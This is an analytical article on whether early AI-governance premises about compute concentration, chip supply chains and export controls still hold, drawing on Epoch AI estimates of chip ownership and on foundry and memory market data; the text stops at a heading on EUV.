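# Technical premises of early AI governance that proved durable

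## What did early AI governance assume about the technology?

AI governance is the study and practice of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers began to define it as a field around 2017, and much of their early work was about hardware: how many chips an advanced system needs, who makes them, who owns them and what they cost. Claims about these matters served as premises, meaning factual claims about the technology on which a policy or an argument rests. By early 2024, governments had based export controls, reporting rules and public computing programmes on a few such premises.

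AI techniques have changed a good deal since then, and some early premises may no longer hold. Structural premises rest on physical or economic facts that change slowly, such as the decades it takes to develop a new kind of chipmaking machine, so they survive a change of technique. Regime-bound premises are true only while a particular way of building AI prevails. Early writers on AI governance did not make this distinction, and it would have been hard to make in 2018.

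### Compute, training and inference

Most of the premises concern compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, with human talent needed for all three. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on vast amounts of data and adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. During inference, the trained network produces an answer or an action from a new input.

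A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but a popular model answers millions of people, so inference can still use more compute in total. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload, and a Google figure that inference used 60 per cent of the company's machine learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Because one figure measures workload and the other measures energy, they support little more than the claim that inference took the larger share.

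Computation is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts. A training run's total FLOP equals the combined rated speed of its chips, in operations per second, multiplied by the number of seconds they run and by the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. Executive Order 14110, which the Biden administration issued in October 2023, required reports on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10²⁶. Real clusters take longer because they fall short of their rated speed.

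Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Published figures for training compute usually cover only the final training run, which produced the released model. R&D compute is a larger total that also includes the earlier experiments and synthetic data generation.

An AI chip is a processor designed for machine-learning calculations. Nvidia's engineers design one such chip, the H100, with specialised software because nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. Nvidia has no factory to make it in, so the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates it on silicon wafers from a supplier such as Shin-Etsu or SUMCO. Machines from the Dutch company ASML print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), and older machines print coarser layers with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which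 has a longer wavelength. Making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The processor is then packaged in one unit with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Eight of these units fill a server system that draws about 10 kilowatts, and a data-centre operator links thousands of systems with high-speed cables. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking.

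When very few suppliers control a step in this chain, they or their governments can deny it to others, which makes the step a chokepoint.

### What the early authors claimed

Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that writers on the effects of AI credited hardware with setting off the boom and then dropped the subject. He thought hardware would also determine who controlled the technology. Training needed so much compute and energy that he expected the most complex models to keep coming from a small number of central facilities, controlled by those who could afford to own or rent them. Inference would spread to phones and other devices as specialised chips matured. He also expected compute to substitute for data. For example, a firm that could simulate farm machinery would no longer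 need decades of records about it. This substitution would favour companies like Google and Facebook that already had the computers.

Hwang used market shares to describe the supply chain. Nvidia held 72.8 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most neural networks ran, in the third quarter of 2017. TSMC had 59 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking in 2016, and its nearest rival had 11 per cent. But the GPU figure includes chips for video games, and the chipmaking figure includes chips for every use. Hwang could therefore show that the industry around AI chips was concentrated, but he had to infer how concentrated the supply of AI chips themselves was.

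He concluded that hardware gives policymakers "one tangible point of control" because chips and their manufacture are concentrated in fewer hands than software or data, and are easier to monitor and harder to move out of a regulator's reach. This argument contains most of what later became compute governance. He immediately added that the advantage might not be permanent, because methods that learn from fewer examples could reduce the need for compute, and a country or firm worried about its access to chips would have a reason to invest in those methods.

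Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came out five months later and consists mostly of questions. Dafoe says the key inputs to AI progress are "plausibly" compute, talent, data, insight and money. He also says that if returns to scale persist, a few firms could come to capture most of the value from AI services, because customers bring data and data improves the product. The oligopoly he describes is one of profits and doesn't depend on who owns the chips. The agenda mentions closing off "assets (like compute)" only once, in a question about the pros and cons of doing so.

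The agenda also reports two growth rates. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI estimated that the compute used in leading training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. The research group AI Impacts estimated that price-performance, the computing capacity that a dollar buys, was doubling only every three to five years. Dafoe does not combine the two rates, but together they imply that spending on the largest runs was rising about ninefold a year, because compute was growing almost elevenfold a year while each dollar bought perhaps 15 to 25 per cent more of it. Spending cannot grow that fast for long, so anyone who took the premise of rising cost from these numbers should have expected costs to keep rising, but more slowly.

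Dafoe was more pessimistic about verification than his successors were. He listed easy, public and rapid verification among the conditions for international cooperation, and judged AI harder to verify in this way than other domains, though he allowed that "creative technical possibilities" might help.

The writers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, hedged much less. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography equipment as a key constraint on China's ability to make leading-edge chips, those with features of 45 nanometres and below. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential machines, and Khan recommended that the allies coordinate their export controls. In CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that running the same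 AI application on older AI chips or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more, and that the supply chains for the best chips are in the United States and a few allied democracies. A country cut off from the best chips can therefore still compute, but it pays more for every operation and may pay too much to compete at the frontier.

CSET also stated the premise about cost directly, writing in its summary of a companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, that the computing power for AI "will become increasingly expensive". The brief's evidence includes losses of hundreds of millions of dollars at DeepMind, which it attributes to rising computing costs. This is weak evidence of a general trend, since one laboratory's losses have many causes.

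Another 2020 brief, by Khan and Carrick Flynn, based a policy on the chokepoint. According to CSET's summary, it was in the interest of the United States and other democracies for China to remain reliant on them for state-of-the-art chips. An embargo works against that goal because it gives China more reason to build its own chip industry. Sastry and colleagues report that critics such as Paul Scharre made this objection in 2023, after Washington had stopped the sales. The same factual claim, that the best chips come from a few allied suppliers, therefore supported two conflicting policies.

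### The 2024 synthesis

By February 2024 the argument had taken its standard form. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from industry, universities and civil society, claim that compute matters for frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) and that governments can feasibly govern it.

The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Price-performance doubled only every two to two and a half years, and the rest of the growth came from larger clusters and more spending. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these trends, breaks the growth down differently. It estimates that about 40 per cent came from using more chips, 27 per cent from better chips and 33 per cent from longer training runs, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

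Developers spent the money because of scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and plotting the results. They tend to follow a power law, which in its simplest form is L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute, L is the loss (a measure of error on the training task, such as predicting the next word), and a and b are constants that fit the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻ᵇ, whatever the starting amount. A falling loss does not reliably predict skill at any particular task, which can appear suddenly, and a better algorithm can make the curve steeper. With these caveats, the paper argues that compute is, all else equal, one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact.

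For feasibility they name four properties, and the caveats they attach are as useful as the properties:

- Compute is detectable, because a large AI cluster needs tens of thousands of chips, dozens of megawatts and a building the size of several football fields. An owner could put one underground, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Finding the building also does not tell an inspector what the chips inside are doing.
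- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same moment. Data and algorithms have no such protection once someone has published them.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. There is no comparable way to count talent.
- A concentrated supply chain produces it. The authors give Nvidia over 90 per cent of the design of data-centre GPUs, TSMC the large majority of advanced AI chips, and ASML all of the EUV machines. They add that these facts "could change over time".

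In their comparison of inputs, compute scores "high" on all four properties, while data, algorithms and talent score "high" on none. The scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The shares in the last item also depend on how one defines the market. TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, but across all generations of chip, TSMC and Samsung together had 74 per cent. Hwang's figures have the same problem. A claim about concentration must state its market before anyone can check it.

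*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a plain-language summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors on the full paper, describes the most important limit of regulating compute. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. A rule about compute therefore becomes less effective at controlling any fixed capability, including a dangerous one. It can still cover the leading developers, as long as scaling continues to improve results and they still need the biggest clusters. Compute therefore remains a good basis for regulation if the danger comes from the most capable system in the world at any time, but becomes a weaker one every year if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen. The summary also acknowledges that several of the full paper's authors worked at OpenAI and calls suspicion on that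 account healthy.

Later proposals still rely on these claims. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) repeats the properties almost word for word and warns that countries could eventually build their own chip industries and end the opportunity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that monitors watch the fewer than twenty factories needed to produce AI chips. Hwang described concentration in 2018 as a fact about the industry, but *The Closing Window* (2026) treats it as an asset that governments should "actively" preserve by restricting where chipmaking equipment goes.

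### Five premises and their policies

Out of this literature come five premises definite enough to test.

1. A few firms hold most of the computing power. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market in 2024. They are the core of the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, a group that also takes in Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. "Know your customer" rules rested on this premise. Executive Order 14110 wanted cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented enough compute for a very large training run, which is practical when there are only a few providers to ask.

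2. Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers. The United States relied on this in October 2022, when it barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software for making them. It updated the controls a year later.

3. Frontier training keeps getting more expensive. In 2024 a leading model often cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Public computing programmes for researchers, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and its British counterpart, assumed that universities could not keep up unaided. The same premise reassured regulators that a rule for the largest training runs would fall on a small number of rich companies.

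4. More compute yields more capable AI. The training-compute threshold in the executive order, a number of FLOP above which a model needs scrutiny, makes no sense without it. National investment in computing capacity also assumes that the capacity buys something.

5. Outsiders can see and count large amounts of compute, and can withhold it. This joins three of the properties in Sastry and colleagues' list; the supply chain has its own premise above. The order's reporting rule for large clusters rested on it, as do proposals for an international chip registry and for treaties with inspections.

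Some of these premises depend on others. A government can withhold chips from a rival state only while the rival cannot make good ones itself, so half of the fifth premise fails if the second does. Governments could still detect large data centres, because one that draws 100 megawatts is conspicuous whoever made its chips. If the fourth premise failed and extra compute stopped improving capability, the other four could all remain true but would matter little.

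### How to score a premise

A premise can be tested fairly only if its wording is fixed, and early writers on AI governance do not always supply a fixed wording. Dafoe poses questions, which cannot turn out false, and Hwang warns that everything might change, which is compatible with almost any outcome. A fair test therefore uses the version of the premise on which the policy depended. Export controls, for instance, depended both on a concentrated chip industry and on China being unable to replace its suppliers quickly enough to undermine the controls.

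A premise, as worded, held if events went in the direction claimed, the size was about right, and the policy built on it still makes sense. It held in a changed form if the direction was right but the size or scope needs rewriting, and the policy works once adjusted to match. It failed if the direction reversed or if no reasonable adjustment would rescue the policy.

The premise that training compute is growing quickly can hold even if the estimated rate changes. Dafoe quoted a doubling time of 3.5 months for the leading systems, and Sastry and colleagues later gave about six months for a broader set of notable models. The samples differ, so the gap does not measure a slowdown. But if six months had been the right figure for both, compute would still have been growing, and the case for subsidizing universities would still hold, since it only requires costs to grow faster than their budgets.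 A FLOP threshold extrapolated from the faster rate would be badly off within two years and need a new number, because compute grows more than a hundredfold in that time if it doubles every 3.5 months, but only sixteenfold if it doubles every six.

The check on policy can also override the other two. Even if ASML remained the only maker of EUV machines for another decade, as the early papers described, the premise behind the export controls would fail if Chinese firms learned to make competitive AI chips in quantity without those machines.

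## Do a few firms still hold most of the computing power?

Neither Hwang nor Dafoe measured who owned AI chips. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, came closest among early works to measuring a gap between large firms and everyone else. They used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to compare who published before and after 2012, when deep learning (neural networks with many layers) unexpectedly took off. Large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while mid-ranked and lower-ranked universities lost ground. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the divergence to unequal access to computing power, which they called the "compute divide".

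Their evidence was about papers, though, and only indirectly about chips. A firm can also publish more because it pays researchers better, and a university can fall far behind Google even if thousands of companies own AI chips. The "know your customer" rules of 2023 depended on a stronger premise, that most of the world's AI compute belongs to so few owners that an official could easily contact them all.

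The premise has held for ownership of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to about five million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

### From chip sales to a share

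Owners rarely publish how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates how many of each type the main designers have sold, mostly from the designers' revenue and average prices. It converts each type into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion such operations a second and Amazon's Trainium2 chip performs 1,299 trillion, so one Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

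The last step is to assign the chips to owners. This is easy for chips that a company designs for itself, so Epoch AI assigns all TPUs through 2025 to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many customers and often sells to them through server assemblers. But Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025. Because that total includes sales of products like gaming cards, Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue at 21 per cent.

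Big buyers pay less per chip, so their share of revenue understates their share of chips. If the hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at one half and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, they get 3 to 6 per cent more chips. Epoch AI also checks the results against capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at its 2024 level of 11 per cent, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, even though Meta was building heavily for AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13 per cent.

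The total for the five is more reliable than the figure for any one of them. If Epoch AI has given Amazon too many Nvidia chips and Microsoft too few, the errors cancel in the total, which Nvidia's own statements also constrain. But Nvidia reports on "large cloud service providers" in some quarters and "hyperscalers" in others, and Epoch AI has to assume that only the second category includes Meta. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and the one for Oracle comes from a single firm. An undated Epoch AI newsletter item based on the same dataset gives a share of about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. The rise is similar in size, but the level is several points lower, which suggests that the exact percentage is only approximate.

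Other weaknesses bias the figures in different directions. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and including them would raise the share a little. The figures count chips sold, but a chip may sit unused for weeks or months after the sale. Outside investors also own part of some data centres that Epoch AI assigns to a single technology company.

The conversion to H100-equivalents could matter most, because it compares chips by their rated speeds and Google's lead depends on TPUs, which account for almost four million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. But even if TPUs counted for nothing, the five companies would still hold about 64 per cent of the world's computing power, down from 71.

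### What happened after 2025

Epoch AI's series stops in December 2025 because its figures for the following quarter were not final. Nvidia's accounts are more recent but give only a partial view. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Of that, $60.1 billion, or 56 per cent, came from hyperscale customers, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*. A year earlier, those customers had supplied $35.1 billion of $51.2 billion, or 69 per cent.

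These percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because the categories don't match. Nvidia said that in the quarter ending in January 2026, its top five customers increased their spending and made up slightly over half of data-centre revenue. That revenue had grown 22 per cent, to around $62 billion, so the top five accounted for perhaps $33 billion. But Nvidia now reports $35.1 billion in hyperscale revenue for the quarter before, when the top five were supposedly spending less. The new hyperscale category must therefore include more than the old top five.

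The fall from 69 to 56 per cent within the new category is real and large. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) attributes the other 44 per cent to frontier labs and "neoclouds", young companies that mainly rent out AI chips, but Libnanews notes that the group also includes industrial companies and other enterprises. The group's share was slightly higher in the previous quarter, at 45.3 per cent.

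A lower share of new sales changes who owns the total stock only gradually, but the change is faster when the stock triples in a year, as it did in 2025. Suppose it triples again in 2026, from 20 million to 60 million H100-equivalents. The five start with about 14 million and need 30 million to keep half, so they must acquire 16 million of the 40 million new units, or 40 per cent. They probably acquired at least that many. Even if their share of Nvidia's sales was ten points below the 56 per cent for the wider category, it would still exceed 40 per cent, and they also add their own TPUs and Trainiums. Keeping 71 per cent of the stock is much harder, and their share has probably slipped.

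### Owning compute and using it

Some companies that train frontier models use computing power that other companies own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half.

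OpenAI's share is a range mostly because the number of chips running worldwide is uncertain. OpenAI had disclosed a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which Josh You converted into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Worldwide chip sales had reached about 20 million, but not all of those chips were running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11 per cent of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14 per cent.

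Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives fuller estimates. SpaceXAI is the developer formerly called xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
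| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of a world total of 16 million. If the total is 12 million, they are 51 per cent, which would contradict Josh You's claim of "less than half". But the longer installation time that lowers the total would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, since Epoch AI derives those from chips their parent companies have bought. With that correction the share is about 47 per cent, which is still just under half.

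These figures vary a good deal in reliability. Epoch AI can check its figure for OpenAI against the company's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The figure for Anthropic starts from an estimate that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its investors. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the approximately 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Google had running. Google says that half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the rest, or 46 per cent of the total.

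Josh You suggests that the rest may go to smaller developers of language models, companies that run models anyone can download, and uses outside language, such as video generation and biology. Recommender systems are among the largest of these uses. Analysts thought in mid-2025 that choosing posts and advertisements took roughly half of Meta's AI compute.

Early writers seldom distinguished between owning compute and using it. A few firms do own most of it, but no small group of frontier developers uses most of it yet.

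Because ownership is concentrated, a regulator has a short list of companies that can count their chips, report large customers and cut one off if a government orders it. Rules about customers reach less than 71 per cent of the world's compute, though, because they miss the half of Google's chips that serve Google and all of Meta's, since Meta has no cloud division. A single cloud provider also can't see everything a large customer does. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed contracts with Amazon and Google, so an official who wanted its total compute would have to combine several companies' reports or ask OpenAI.

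It is often better to ask the developer, because only the developer knows what it is training and how it has tested the result. A rule about those things works as long as few companies build frontier models, whatever their share of the world's chips. A government that wanted to cap AI computing in general would have to apply the cap to the chips' owners, because more than half of the computing would probably continue elsewhere if it capped only the five developers.

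The companies using the chips can also change much faster than the companies owning them. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis that had served xAI's own models. It holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to nearly a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. No chip changed owner, so a register of owners would not have shown the deal unless it also recorded leases.

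### Will the leading labs absorb the rest?

Josh You thinks the use of computing power may become much more concentrated. In what he calls a "naïve illustration", OpenAI and Anthropic start with a joint share of 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 per cent after 2.4 years and 80 per cent after 4.8, and passes 100 per cent in the sixth year. Since that is impossible, one of the growth rates has to change before then.

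The result depends mostly on the gap between the two growth rates. The starting share matters much less. At 15 per cent, the lower end of Josh You's estimate for the two companies, everything happens exactly one year later, because 15 times 4/3 is 20. Small changes in the world's growth rate have a far larger effect:

| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to double a 20 per cent share | Years to reach 80 per cent |
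|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 3.5× | 5.2 | 10.4 |

The evidence for the gap is thin. It rests mainly on OpenAI's growth over two years, from a rounded 0.2 gigawatts to 1.9, and on a single year in which the world's stock tripled. Josh You himself says this isn't enough to draw stable trend lines. The gap probably persisted through 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025, while the hyperscalers planned to increase capital spending by around 70 per cent.

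The following year, 2027, looks less certain. OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity. If that means 12, as Josh You assumes for the sake of argument, its electrical capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025. New chips have been giving OpenAI about a third more computation per watt each year, so its compute would grow about 3.35-fold a year. If Anthropic grew at the same rate and the world's total compute kept tripling each year, the two companies' combined share would take more than six years to double. That probably underestimates their combined growth, because Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI.

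The labs' chips are part of the world's total, so if the labs' compute quadruples each year while the total only triples, as the projection assumes, everyone else's must grow less than threefold, and more slowly each year. When the labs hold 20 per cent, the rest of the world's compute still grows 2.75-fold. Once they hold two-thirds, it stops growing, and beyond that it shrinks. To reach 80 per cent on these assumptions, the labs would have to take working chips away from Google's search engine, Meta's advertising and every other user. The 80 per cent figure is therefore mainly evidence that the gap in growth rates can't last, though a doubled share by about 2028 is plausible if it lasts until then. It seems more likely that the labs would slow down before reaching 80 per cent, or that their demand would make the world's total grow faster, which would take much more money.

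### Why the same companies stayed in front

An owner of AI compute has to spend most of the money before it earns any. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, expected capital spending of $30 to 35 billion in 2026, after revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025. A company spending so far beyond its revenue depends on lenders and investors. Microsoft spent about $110 billion in 2025 and Meta $72 billion, but both could pay for much of it from their existing, very profitable businesses. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

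Large cloud companies are also less likely to be left with idle chips. Google can rent a TPU to Anthropic, run its own Gemini models on it or use it for advertising. A new company with two or three customers is in trouble if one leaves. The large companies also had long-standing cloud customers to sell to when demand for AI arrived.

Scarcity probably helped them too, but the evidence is mixed. GPU rental prices rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and buyers who order early and in bulk have an advantage in a tight market. Google and Amazon can also use chips they designed themselves when Nvidia's are in short supply. But Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports and invests in neoclouds to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market, and at least some neoclouds get early access to new chips.

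The neoclouds are the most obvious evidence against this concentration. CoreWeave grew from 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 to about 520,000 three years later, equivalent to some 850,000 H100s. That is still only about 4 per cent of the world's total, and CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. It also depends heavily on one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, which supplied 72 per cent of its revenue in 2025. A regulator has a new owner to deal with, but much of that owner's computing power serves a company already on the list.

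In-house chips have so far made ownership more concentrated. The five companies own about 60 per cent of Nvidia's chips by computing power, but their overall share is 71 per cent, largely because Google and Amazon own all the chips they design. In data centres, specialised chips have mostly added to the holdings of companies that already had the most computing power. Hwang had expected such chips to spread inference to phones and other devices.

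State-backed projects have had more success in dispersing ownership. "Sovereign AI" made up 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and the company names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources of demand. But "sovereign AI" is a marketing term, and the chips usually belong to companies, many of them neoclouds that governments have chosen to support. The projects add owners outside the United States, but states themselves own few of the chips.

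The official figures for China probably make computing power look more concentrated than it is. Epoch AI gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, a falling share. That leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimated at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 13 per cent, still well below Google's. The hyperscalers' 71 per cent share would not change, since Epoch AI assumes the smuggled chips came from other buyers. Neither estimate of the Chinese share includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

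A more serious challenge to the hyperscalers' share may come from their own customers. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own outright, and if deliveries go to plan, it will receive 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs made in 2026. If OpenAI did the same on a large scale, the five hyperscalers would own a smaller share of the world's compute. A know-your-customer rule for cloud providers would also not cover those chips, because the developers would own them rather than rent them.

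## Does making advanced AI chips still depend on a few suppliers?

Yes. TSMC has a larger share of contract chipmaking than it did when Hwang described the industry in 2018. ASML is still the only company that sells commercial EUV machines, and three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Buyers can choose from more chip designers because Google and Amazon now design AI chips that are made in large numbers, but TSMC makes both companies' chips. Export controls were also based on the assumption that China could not quickly replace these suppliers. That has held for EUV machines, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has found an expensive way to make advanced chips without them.

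The design shares below are based on shipments in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The fabrication shares are estimates by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts ASML's share of shipments of immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water, at 90 per cent. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) put its market share for these machines at 98.7 per cent in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

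| Step | Main suppliers | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 21.6%, AMD 5.0%, Amazon 4.9%, Huawei 2.9% | Computing capacity shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Revenue from contract chipmaking of all kinds, second quarter of 2026 |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | Commercial machines |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML 90–98.7% | Machines, on two estimates |
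| EUV optics | Zeiss | Sole supplier to ASML |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all production |
| Packaging | TSMC | Most AI processors |

### More designers, one manufacturer

Nvidia still had 93 per cent of the GPU count at the end of 2025, with AMD the only other supplier included. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave it over 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs. Its share in the table is much lower because the table also counts Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainiums and Huawei's chips.

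Google's sales to other AI developers are better evidence that chip design has spread to more companies. Anthropic committed to as many as one million TPUs in October 2025, and Meta entered talks about a multi-billion-dollar deployment the following February, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Google claims that its Ironwood TPU costs about 44 per cent less per chip to own and run than one of Nvidia's GB200 servers. This is the seller's figure and is based on Google's own costs, but Anthropic's order suggests that outside buyers also see TPUs as a real alternative.

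This does little to weaken American export controls, since AMD, Google and Amazon are also American companies. Manufacturing also remains as concentrated as before. TSMC makes the AI chips for all four American designers, which together supplied 97 per cent of the computing capacity in the table.

TSMC's share of contract chipmaking has grown from the 59 per cent that Hwang reported for 2016. TrendForce's full-year figures, reported in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), are 64.4 per cent for 2024 and 69.9 per cent for 2025. The share reached 72.5 per cent in mid-2026. These are shares of revenue, so they partly reflect prices. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue grew 2 per cent although it shipped slightly fewer wafers, because its average price rose. The figures also cover chips for every purpose, as Hwang's did, so they understate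 TSMC's share of AI chipmaking. Demand for AI servers had filled its 3- and 5-nanometre production lines by the second quarter of 2026.

Chinese chipmakers have added a lot of capacity for older generations of chip without gaining market share. SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip together had about 9.7 per cent of the market in 2022 and 8.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Most of the market's growth is in advanced chips, which the Chinese firms sell little of. TSMC took 78.7 per cent of the revenue that the ten largest contract chipmakers added that quarter.

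### Memory becomes scarce

Three companies already made nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Demand has since outgrown their factories. HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so a manufacturer that moves a tenth of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM gives up 10 per cent of its output in gigabytes and gets only about 3 per cent back.

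This is why the shortage spread to phones and personal computers. In March 2026, TrendForce expected rising memory prices to reduce demand for mainstream devices later in the year. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* mentions a price of $500 for 32 gigabytes of computer memory. In December, a Hindustan Times article said that prices were still soaring and that the industry was counting on new Chinese supply of older memory chips to bring them down.

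HBM is a chokepoint because it depends on three suppliers, whether or not it is scarce. The United States and South Korea could have denied it to China just as easily in 2024, when it was less scarce. The shortage mainly affects chip designers outside China, who may have to wait for memory even if they have reserved capacity at TSMC. It should ease when new factories open, but a fourth HBM supplier would need years to match the other three.

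Memory makers also depend more on contract chipmaking than they used to. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a chip that controls the memory above it, and the newest generation, HBM4, needs a more advanced one. Samsung makes its own base dies, while SK Hynix arranged in 2024 for TSMC to make some of its. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which mounts the processor and memory side by side on a finely wired slice of silicon, though ASE, Amkor and Intel offer similar packaging. A stoppage in Taiwan would therefore interrupt processors, packaging and part of the memory supply at once.

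### How EUV works

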